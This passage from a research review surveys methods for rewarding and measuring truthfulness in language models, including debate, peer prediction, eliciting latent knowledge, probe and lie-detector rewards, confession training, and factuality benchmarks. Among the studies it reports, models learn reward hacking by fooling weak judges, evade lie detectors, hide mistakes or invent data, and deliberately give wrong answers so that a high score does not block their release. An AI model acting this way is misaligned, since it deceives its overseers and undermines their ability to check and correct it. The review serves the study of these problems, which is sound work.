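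The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and most results near the threshold come from one or a few runs. Bottman and Oblomkov did not try the schedule on code, and they left out standard GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which changes the threshold. The rule still gives developers something to measure before training, namely how often the model's attempts succeed.

### Debate

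In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that it would be easier to expose a false claim than to defend one. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found smaller and less consistent benefits when the judge could see the same material as the debaters. Part of the benefit that Khan and colleagues found may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

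Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when debate helps a judge who has all the material. One model solved a programming or logic problem, and a second model, the critic, could agree or disagree with the solution. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, adding the critic reduced the rate at which the judge accepted wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, compared with when the judge heard only the solver's defence. The rate at which the judge rejected correct solutions barely changed.

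In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs a critic that spots errors better than the judge and a judge that checks the critic's claims, though this conclusion rests on only five pairings. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, so a single critique may be enough.

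Debate helped human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Across several experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of individual judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while an exchange with a single expert produced no improvement. But random guessing would score 50%, and the study deliberately included many people who started with a false belief. Debate corrected some of these beliefs but did not make the judges reliable.

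Results for model judges were mixed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges. Weighting votes by confidence raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no panel method significantly helped the models.

These studies did not use the judge's verdicts to train the debaters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did so at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, training a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and accuracy fell as the reward rose. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when the same model also played a critic.

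| Reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and known answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because a developer without known answers could not tell when to stop training. However, the critic learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, until the researchers limited critiques to 150 words.

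A mathematical solution contains most of what a critic needs to find an error, but checking a bare claim that a station opened in 1871 requires outside evidence. A critic with a newspaper from 1874 could help the judge. If neither side has a source, the judge can only choose the more persuasive argument.

### Training answers to be checkable

Developers can also train a model to write answers that a weaker grader can check. In a prover–verifier game, one model (the prover) writes solutions and a smaller one (the verifier) learns to tell right from wrong. The prover sometimes has to write convincing wrong solutions, which teaches the verifier to resist them. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, define a checkable prover by two conditions:

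- Completeness: the verifier accepts the prover's solution whenever it is correct.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even one designed to fool it.

Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that this training made solutions easier to check but less often correct. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics was about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They called the difference a "legibility tax".

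To make solutions easier to check without making them less accurate, Kim and Lee split the work between a solver, which learns only to be correct, and a translator, which rewrites the solver's solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. In their experiment with small, older models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, while their version of the original game reached only 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The verifier learned from problems with known answers, so the method helps with unknown answers only if the verifier's skill carries over to those problems.

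Ordinary training does not by itself produce explanations that help raters tell right answers from wrong ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models' explanations do this, and found that more accurate models did no better and often did worse. One test used wrong mathematics answers from an 8-billion-parameter model that raters had accepted without an explanation. Adding the model's explanation led raters to notice the error 72% of the time when the model had been fine-tuned on examples, but only 60% after it was further trained on preferences.

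Comparing several attempts at a mathematics problem helped graders judge answers, because disagreements between the attempts pointed to errors. For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues had to add results from an outside fact-check. Changing the style of an explanation did not help, nor did matching its wording to the model's confidence.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards an answer for helping to predict what others will say, so it needs no reference answer. Economists developed it to get honest reports from people whose reports nobody could check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. A small model, called the expert, estimates the probability of another model's answer before and after reading the answer under test. The score is

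ln P(other answer | tested answer) − ln P(other answer).

Suppose the expert gives a 20% probability that another model will name 1874 for our station. After reading an answer that cites the line's first timetable, it raises the probability to 60%. If the other model does name 1874, the tested answer scores ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. An invented story that lowered the probability to 10% would score about −0.7.

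Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share background beliefs, honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning no model can raise its expected score by being the only one to deceive. No other equilibrium gives a higher expected score. If background beliefs differ, the result still holds approximately for a large and varied group of models.

To test peer prediction, researchers first trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, then trained it on answers with high and low peer-prediction scores. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 0.135 billion parameters. A conventional model judge with 7 billion parameters did worse. But peer-prediction training had little effect on models that had not first been trained to deceive, so the experiment mainly shows that the method can undo deception that was deliberately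 trained in.

The theorem also concerns honesty rather than truth. If every model has learned the wrong answer, 1871, from the same mistaken web pages, a model that honestly answers 1871 earns a high score because its answer predicts the others well. Qiu and colleagues leave open what happens when models collude, for example by agreeing on a false answer.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model may represent a fact that its grader cannot observe. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report such facts. Their report, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of a diamond guarded by a camera. One model, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show, and a second, the reporter, answers questions using the predictor's internal state. A thief could steal the diamond and cover the camera with a screen that shows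 the diamond still in place. The predictor may represent the theft, but a person watching the camera feed sees nothing wrong.

Training could produce either a "direct translator", which reports what the predictor represents, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the camera would believe. When the person's belief is right, both reporters give the same answer and receive the same reward. In the screen case, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the person labels this case "safe", training favours the human simulator.

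The same problem can arise with our station. Suppose the archive wrongly gives the year as 1871, but a model has inferred 1874 from other sources. It will answer 1874 if it has learned to report what it represents, and 1871 if it has learned to predict the archivist. The grader cannot distinguish these two possibilities on any question where the archive is right.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, but each main family of proposals still had a counterexample. One proposal rewarded the reporter when its answers helped another AI with a task, but the reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words without answering truthfully. Another penalised the reporter for changing its answer when the predictor's internal state changed only slightly. But a small internal change, such as inserting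 "not", can represent a large change in the world.

These counterexamples describe what could go wrong in the worst case, and ARC based some of them on pessimistic assumptions about how models represent the world. The counterexamples do not show that ordinary training produces human simulators, but they mean that a reporter's good record on checkable questions is not enough to show that it will tell the truth on questions graders cannot check.

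### Grading disputed claims

Suppose seven in ten historians date a station's opening to 1874 and the rest to 1871. A developer could reward answers that give the majority date, answers that attribute each date to the historians who support it, or answers that express uncertainty about the date.

Grading by consensus accepts the answer 1874 and rejects 1871. This suits questions that the evidence has largely settled, but it penalises a minority view that later proves right. Huang and colleagues therefore let labels be revised. A model that disagrees with a label can submit evidence, and the label changes if an auditor finds the new case stronger. They also allow the label "inconclusive", so a grader doesn't have to treat every claim as true or false.

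Grading by **attribution** means checking whether a source made the claim credited to it. "The railway company's own history gives 1871" is true if the book gives that date, even if the date is wrong, and anyone with the book can check it. But Huang and colleagues warn that a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. A model rewarded for attribution alone could defend almost any position by finding one source that supports it.

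Grading by **expressed uncertainty** rewards the model for stating how likely each date is. The squared penalty for stated confidence normally requires a known answer, but a developer could instead score each response against the verdict of a randomly chosen historian. The model would then do best by giving 1874 a probability of 70%. This teaches the model what share of historians favor a date, which may differ from the probability that the date is right, since the seven who chose 1874 may all rely on the same newspaper.

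An answer can report both the majority view and a source that disagrees: "Most historians say 1874, but the railway company's own history says 1871." A grader can check the first claim by surveying the literature and the second by looking in the company's history. The same format would mislead on a question that the evidence has settled, because it would make a discredited view look like a serious alternative. The grader therefore still has to judge the consensus to decide which questions suit this format.

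## Rewards from internal signals and self-reports

A model may hold useful information about a claim it made even when the grader has no evidence about it. Its activations may differ between facts it recalls and facts it invents, and it may be able to report that it guessed. Researchers have based rewards on both. One method rewards the model according to the output of a probe that reads its activations. The other asks the model for a second output, called a confession, and rewards it for describing the faults of the first.

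### From a probe to a reward

To train a probe, a developer runs many labelled true and false statements through a model and records the activations at a chosen layer as a list of numbers, h. The simplest kind of probe then estimates

P(false) = σ(w·h + b),

where σ is the same function that turns reward-model scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, until the estimate is high for most of the false statements and low for most of the true ones.

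If the finished probe gives "The station opened in 1871" an 80% probability of being false, the developer could reward the claim with 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Only the labelled examples need an outside check, and after that, scoring a claim takes little more computation than running the model.

A probe may still classify a falsehood as true if the model has absorbed it as fact. Ordinary probes did this with most of the falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues implanted.

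### Correcting and retracting claims

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to repair its own long answers. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. They collected Gemma's answers to factual questions and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check the claims with web search. They then trained four probes on the results:

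- The first finds the words in an answer that make a checkable claim.
- The second estimates whether that claim is a hallucination.
- The third estimates whether a retraction properly withdraws a false claim.
- The fourth estimates whether a correction replaces a false claim with a true one.

Suppose the second probe flags "The station opened in 1871". In a separate context, Gemma then chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a response to match. If it retracts or corrects the claim, the reward is the matching probe's score multiplied by two scores that Gemma itself gives, one for readability and one for staying on topic. Retracting a claim is easier than finding the right year, so the researchers adjusted the reward to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60 to 40.

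With the probes running alongside it, the trained model hallucinated 58% less than the original. For every 100 hallucinations in the original model's answers, the reduction breaks down as follows:

| Source of the reduction | Hallucinations removed |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the text improve what the model writes next | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve the errors themselves | 13 |

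Only the first part remains if a developer releases the trained model without the probes. The second part is the largest because a model that has just corrected a date is less likely to base further claims on the wrong date, and may also become more careful in general. Much of this effect occurs without the training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the work, reports that placing corrections in the text removed 24.9% of hallucinations even with the original model. The 58% also depends on generating 32 responses to each flagged claim and choosing among them with the probes.

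The probes flagged only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and about 15% of the claims they flagged were correct. Of the hallucinations they caught, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. Out of 100 hallucinations, the system resolved about 32, mishandled 24 and missed 44.

The trained model improved without saying less, unlike several of the models trained with fact-checking rewards. Without corrections in the text, its answers averaged 63.4 checkable claims, compared with 63.6 for the original. Gemini preferred its answers in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons. Most benchmark scores barely changed, though MMLU fell by 2 points.

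The clearest advantage of the probes is their lower cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. The probes also did better than asking Gemma to rate its own repairs from 1 to 10. When each method chose among 256 candidates, the probes' choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about its errors that its written ratings did not. Goodfire suggests that earlier training may have rewarded the model for confidently making things up, or that the model may not treat every question as a request for facts, since people also ask it for fiction.

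The final evaluation used much the same Gemini checking procedure that supplied the probes' labels. The researchers audited a sample by hand, but a mistake Gemini makes consistently could affect both the reward and the evaluation result.

### Lie detectors and preference labels

A probe can also influence training indirectly, by selecting which answers a careful rater should check. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this with conversations in which a user asks about facts the model has been given. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

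The researchers trained a lie detector, a simple probe like those above, on 5% of the examples and used it to screen the rest. They simulated cheap raters who prefer lies, and expensive raters who see the answers that the detector flags and prefer the truth. A lie earned 2 points if the detector missed it and −1 if the detector caught it, while a truthful answer earned 1 point. These points set the probability that the simulated raters would choose each answer in a pair, so they chose a missed lie over the truth about 73% of the time and a detected lie over the truth about 12% of the time.

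If the detector catches a share d of lies, and the model lies without regard to which ones it catches, a lie earns on average

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d.

A lie therefore earns less on average than the 1 point for the truth whenever d, the share of lies detected, is above one third. A detector that caught 57% of lies was still not good enough, because reinforcement learning shifted the model towards lies that the detector missed.

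| Training method | Share of lies the detector catches | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 57% | 93% |
| Direct training on answer pairs | 82% | 15% |

A sensitive detector and a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model both favoured honesty. With reinforcement learning, the share of deceptive answers rose above 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, strengthening the penalty brought deception down towards zero. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90%. The protection from the penalty depends on starting from a fairly honest model.

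The third was training on existing pairs of answers, which kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Reinforcement learning gives a model direct feedback on which of its own lies succeed, while a model trained on existing pairs gets far less.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found in a follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, that the method works better on larger models. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies during labelling, the share of answers that were deceptive and undetected after training fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The larger models' reward models were often better at learning the raters' preference for undetected lies, but the larger models started out less deceptive, which outweighed this effect.

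A detector that works on one kind of text may raise too many false alarms on another. When set to catch most lies, a detector trained on text from other models flagged more than half of the truthful answers written by an 8-billion-parameter model. Expensive raters would then have to check most of the truthful answers, which removes much of the saving. Surprisingly, penalising every flagged answer without review worked about as well as having raters check them, even with many false alarms.

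Both studies count an answer as deceptive only if it conflicts with information in the conversation, so they test whether a model reports facts it has been given, not whether it recalls the right year for our station. Both also use simulated raters, and every comparison pairs a truthful answer with a deceptive one. Such pairs are rare in ordinary preference data.

### A confession after the answer

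OpenAI's method asks the model to report on itself in words. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the order of events:

1. The user asks a question and the model answers as usual.
2. A system message then asks for a confession.
3. The model lists the instructions and goals that its answer should have satisfied, judges whether it satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult decisions.
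4. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.

The score affects only the confession. If the model earned a high reward by cheating on the task, it keeps that reward and earns more by admitting the cheating. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, confession training made up 25% of the training process and used different examples from task training.

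Asking a model for a separate record may achieve little without a reward or instruction to be honest. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) reports a test without such a reward, using 100 logs in which a request to an outside program was still pending. The model's answer did not mention this in 73 of the logs. Asking for a structured record alongside the answer reduced the number only to 70, while the instruction "Be honest" reduced it to 9.

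OpenAI tested the trained model on 12 evaluations designed to provoke bad behaviour, including hallucination, cheating and breaking instructions. Particle.news' *OpenAI Tests 'Confession' Channel to Get AI Models to Admit Misbehavior* reports that when the model misbehaved, it confessed 74.3% of the time on average. OpenAI also reports a false-negative rate of 4.4%, which seems to conflict with the first figure, since that figure implies the model failed to confess 25.7% of the time.

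The two figures have different denominators. OpenAI's false-negative rate is the number of cases in which the model misbehaved and did not confess, divided by the number of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. If a model misbehaves in 17 of 100 cases and confesses in 13 of those 17, its false-negative rate is 4%, but it leaves about 24% of its misbehaviour unreported. A test that rarely provokes misbehaviour would give a low false-negative rate even if the model rarely confessed.

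The five hallucination tests are more informative. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that the model hallucinated and confessed in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without confessing in 2.9%. In 42.2% it neither hallucinated nor confessed, and in 11% it confessed to a hallucination that had not happened. (These figures leave about 5% of cases unclassified.) The model thus confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed on about a fifth of its sound answers, so an application that withheld every answer with a confession would lose those too.

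### Why an honest confession can be easier

The confession's grader can make mistakes, so a model could in principle learn to write confessions that fool it. Barak, Wu and colleagues argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026) that honesty is usually the easier way to earn this reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of passing with a program that only appears to work, so cheating earns more reward on average. In the confession, the model could try to fool the grader, again with a 50% chance of success, or show how it cheated. The honest confession earns more reward on average if the grader accepts it more than half the time, which is likely because the grader only has to check one specific fault.

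OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to label sentences with the required word count even when the actual count was different, so the grader accepted more and more wrong answers. Meanwhile, the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

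A wrong word count is easy to demonstrate, though. If a model guesses that our station opened in 1871 and then confesses to guessing, the grader has much less to check. It may also struggle to reject an unnecessary confession of doubt about a correct year. We therefore learn less from the weak-grader test about factual claims than about broken instructions.

A model cannot confess an error it does not know about. VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* describes a model that hallucinates a fact and represents it as correct. An honest confession from this model would say that the answer was accurate. OpenAI found that almost all failed confessions came from confusion, due to either ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed. This suggests that deliberate concealment is rare, but it also means that confessions are least useful for the false claims a model holds most firmly.

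In a later analysis of a newer version, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say plainly that it had failed an objective instead of expressing doubt. Results got worse on one evaluation, in which models deliberately gave wrong answers because a high score would prevent their release. The model often admitted the wrong answers but did not give the reason.

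Confession training doesn't require known answers, so OpenAI could add it to many kinds of reinforcement learning. But it detects bad behaviour rather than preventing it. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*).

### Does training spoil the measure?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* applies this to interpretability methods, which read a model's internal workings, and warns that training against them will eventually degrade them. If a developer trains a model against a lie detector and the detector stops flagging lies, the model may have become honest or harder to read, and the developer would have lost a tool for telling which.

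The essay *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* takes this objection seriously but argues against a ban on such research. All training, including training that rewards visible behaviour, applies pressure to an imperfect measure of what developers want. Training also tends to find the easiest change that raises the reward, so a probe that can be fooled may still work if learning the desired behaviour is easier than fooling it. This has to be tested in each case, and Cundy and Gleave found that models sometimes learned the desired behaviour and sometimes fooled the probe.

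One way to protect the probe is to run it on a frozen model. Prasad and colleagues calculated the reward by running the text from the model in training through a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The model in training could therefore increase its reward by changing its text, but not by changing its activations. The text might still mislead the frozen copy, as it can any reward model. But in this experiment, Gemini's verdicts improved along with training, and the reward probes worked equally well on the trained model's own activations. The researchers accept that longer training might change this.

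Whether to freeze the probe's weights during training is a separate choice. The essay warns against retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, because this could push the model towards activations that no similar probe can read. If the probe stays fixed, a developer may be able to train a new one that works afterwards. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), however, suggests that retraining, combined with a variety of probes, could help simple probes remain useful.

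**Held-out probes** are used only to check the result of training, much as developers keep test graders separate from training graders. Cundy and Gleave recommend them, and Bottman and Oblomkov provide some support. After a badly chosen reward taught their model to bluff on the easier logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov could still recover the right verdict from its activations with a probe fitted before training. But their reward did not involve a probe, so nothing in training pushed the model to defeat one.

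A held-out probe may also share the weaknesses of the one used in training. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a new detector on the finished model's activations, and the share of undetected lies stayed about the same. A different kind of check, such as comparing answers with the facts in the conversation, is therefore safer than a second probe of the same design.

The main protection for confessions is that they are rewarded separately from answers. If an admission lowered the reward for the answer, the model would have a reason to stay silent. OpenAI's design removes that reason, but it also limits how developers can use confessions. They can use a confession to find and repair a flawed grader, but penalising the model for each fault it admits would restore the incentive to conceal. Choosing the candidate model that confesses least would have a similar effect, since it favours models that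 stay silent as well as models that behave well.

The rewards are separate, but the same weights produce both the answer and the confession, so training one could affect the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter that is switched off while the model answers. Training the reporter therefore cannot change the answers, but the reporter still has to learn what an honest report is from examples that somebody can judge.

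## Truthfulness benchmarks and what their scoring encourages

After training with any of these rewards, a developer has to check whether the model states fewer falsehoods. The usual tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule that lets anyone compare models. Developers also use benchmark scores to choose between candidate models, so the scoring rule can lead them to pick a model that gives false answers over one that says "I don't know".

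### Short questions answered from memory

TruthfulQA, released in 2021, has 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Larger models of the time tended to do worse, apparently because they had learned the misconceptions better. The original scoring counted "I have no comment" as truthful, so the benchmark also reported how many answers were informative. A high score shows that a model avoids well-known myths, but is little evidence of how well it knows obscure facts. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lists TruthfulQA among the benchmarks that modern models have saturated, meaning scores are too close to the top to tell good models apart.

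OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024 as a harder test. Each of its 4,326 questions has one short answer, usually an obscure one, such as the university where a particular biologist earned his first degree. A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A high score without web search shows that a model remembers many obscure facts.

SimpleQA's combined score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among attempted questions. If c is the share of all questions answered correctly and a is the share attempted, this simplifies to

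F1 = 2c/(1 + a).

Attempting one more question raises F1 on average if the chance of being right is greater than half the current F1. The 30% guess about our station therefore raises the expected score of any model with an F1 below 60%, which includes all 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested in 2025. Models with similar F1 scores can also have very different error rates. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had F1 scores of 28.3% and 28.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. But Opus 4 answered 16% of the questions incorrectly, while Gemini answered 69% incorrectly.

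Google's FACTS suite has separate tests for answering from memory, searching the web, describing images and using supplied documents. To build the memory test, FACTS Parametric, its creators started with questions that interested many users and kept those that were difficult for models (*The FACTS Leaderboard*, 2025). They also required every answer to appear in Wikipedia, so that models would probably have seen it during pretraining. A high score shows that a model can recall facts that were probably in its training data. Because the test leaves out easy questions, a score of 60% would not mean that the model gets 40% of users' ordinary questions wrong.

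### A deduction for wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of the same name from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out easy or ambiguous ones. Models have no access to tools and are told that abstaining is better than answering wrongly.

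A grading model sorts the replies into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. If the right answer is 24.8, for example, "25" is partially correct. The net score is

100 × (correct − incorrect)/all questions,

which is the earlier rule with an error penalty of L = 1. A high net score requires a model to know many answers and to avoid guessing too often when it does not.

In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero on Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience benchmark, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Scores have since risen substantially. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%.

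### Answers with citations

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conversations instead of on single short answers. Each conversation opens with one of 950 questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines or programming, and another model adds two follow-up questions. The instructions require the tested model to cite a source for every factual claim.

For the first three subjects, a judging program extracts claims and reads the cited sources in full, including PDFs. It counts a claim, even a true one, as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or the source does not support it. For programming, a single invented package or function makes the whole response count as a hallucination.

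In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated at a rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search lowered the rate from 53.8% to 38.2%. Search mainly improved the references. On research questions, it reduced the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but the cited source still failed to support 29.5% of claims, partly because models often could not open the PDFs they cited.

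A low hallucination rate on HalluHard shows that a model's citations support what it says, but not that its answers are complete. The judge was fairly reliable on the small sample that Fan and colleagues checked. It agreed with the consensus of two human readers on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while the readers agreed with each other on 92.5%.

Fan and colleagues compared short questions about obscure artworks and papers with questions about invented ones. Models abstained more often on the invented items. The training data may have included traces of a little-known paper, enough to prompt a guess, but nothing about a fictitious one. A benchmark containing only invented items could therefore overstate how often models abstain on obscure real ones.

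### Honesty under pressure

None of these benchmarks can show whether a false answer is mistaken or dishonest. MASK, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, separates the two by prompting the model about the same fact in different ways. Neutral prompts establish how the model answers without pressure to lie. Another prompt adds that pressure, for instance by assigning the model the job of protecting a company's reputation. The honesty score compares the answer under pressure with the neutral answers, while the accuracy score compares the neutral answers with the facts.

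A model is accurate but dishonest if it dates our station to 1874 in response to neutral prompts and then writes 1871 in a press release for a railway company that wants to celebrate an anniversary.

A high honesty score on MASK means that a model under pressure rarely contradicts the answers it gives to neutral prompts. Evasive replies do not count as lies, so a model can also score well by avoiding the question. The neutral answers are only an indirect measure of what the model represents as true, so a model that deliberately gave the same false answer with and without pressure would pass.

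### What a hallucination rate measures

In spring 2026, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience, at 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The two figures are compatible because the benchmark defines the rate as

incorrect/(incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The 86% figure covers only the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not answer correctly. The model therefore gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions (86% of 43%), and its net score was about 57 − 37 = 20.

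Other definitions give very different rates for the same answers. The table also includes SimpleQA results for two OpenAI models. Partially correct answers count as not attempted, and Claude Fable 5.2's wrong answers were calculated from its accuracy and net score.

| Model and benchmark | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted questions | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
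|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, AA-Omniscience | 57% | 37% | 39% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 13% | 57% |
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 54% | 33% |

The last column measures how often a model says something false when it fails to give the right answer. By this measure, Claude Fable 5.2 looks worse than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gave fewer than half as many wrong answers. The models were tested on different questions, so this comparison shows only how the definitions differ. A user deciding how far to trust an answer needs the share of attempted questions that the model got wrong.

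A model can get a low rate by AA-Omniscience's definition without much knowledge. Artificial Analysis lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon as the best current models on this measure, both at 4%, followed at 8% by LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters. One possible reason, given by OpenAI, is that a small model that has no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that has some must estimate whether its Māori is good enough to answer.

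### Wrong answers without a hedge

Counts of wrong answers also leave out how sure the model sounded. SimpleQA Verified ignores hedging as long as the model commits to an answer. A right answer gets full credit and a wrong one gets none, whether or not the model adds that it is unsure. If a reply lists several candidates without choosing one, the grader marks it as not attempted.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models hedge without being asked to. They gave five openly available models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with an essential detail removed. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

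Models used hedges such as "I think" or "might" in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so a hedge was a weak warning of error. Most of the unhedged errors were plain statements, and only 2.1% of wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". The instructions asked for concise answers, and the researchers turned reasoning off or set it as low as possible, which may have reduced hedging.

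When an essential detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of prompts. They answered the rest, nearly always as if nothing were missing, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% when the question was complete. They hedged their wrong answers about as rarely on incomplete questions as on complete ones.

### Label errors

Sadi and colleagues found that both of their raters had marked many requests for clarification as incorrect, although these were abstentions under the study's rules. The raters agreed closely because they made the same mistake, and the researchers had to change 247 labels.

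Answer keys also contain errors. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scores 95.1%, so these errors could account for much of the remaining 4.9%.

Haas and colleagues found more problems when they prepared SimpleQA Verified. After removing similar questions and balancing the topics, they checked the sources for the remaining 1,218 questions and dropped 145 (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. This share is higher than 3% probably in part because, when choosing among similar questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. A good model will appear to fail a question if the answer key is wrong, so choosing hard questions also selects for wrong answer keys. FACTS Parametric and AA-Omniscience also select for difficulty and could have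 the same problem.

Strict grading can mark close answers wrong even when the answer key is correct. SimpleQA's grader rejected 8,333 as the number of United Nations volunteers in 2019 because the reference answer was 8,282. Haas and colleagues added acceptable ranges for such answers, which raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same questions.

The choice of questions can also distort a score. SimpleQA contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and almost a third of its answers were dates. A model that was unusually good or bad at dates would get a misleading score.

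### Leakage and saturation

Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in training data, and a model may then recite answers it would not otherwise have known. Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark's peculiarities without copying any answers. Keeping some questions private reduces both risks.

Comparing scores on public and private questions can reveal leakage. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience v1.1 in October 2026, it tested 86 models on both sets. The average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, and the two scores were almost perfectly correlated. This match does not show that the benchmark is safe from leakage, because Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced the old public questions with a new set calibrated to match the private one, and models had not yet had a chance to train on it. Against this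 baseline, a later rise in public scores relative to private ones would suggest that the public questions had leaked.

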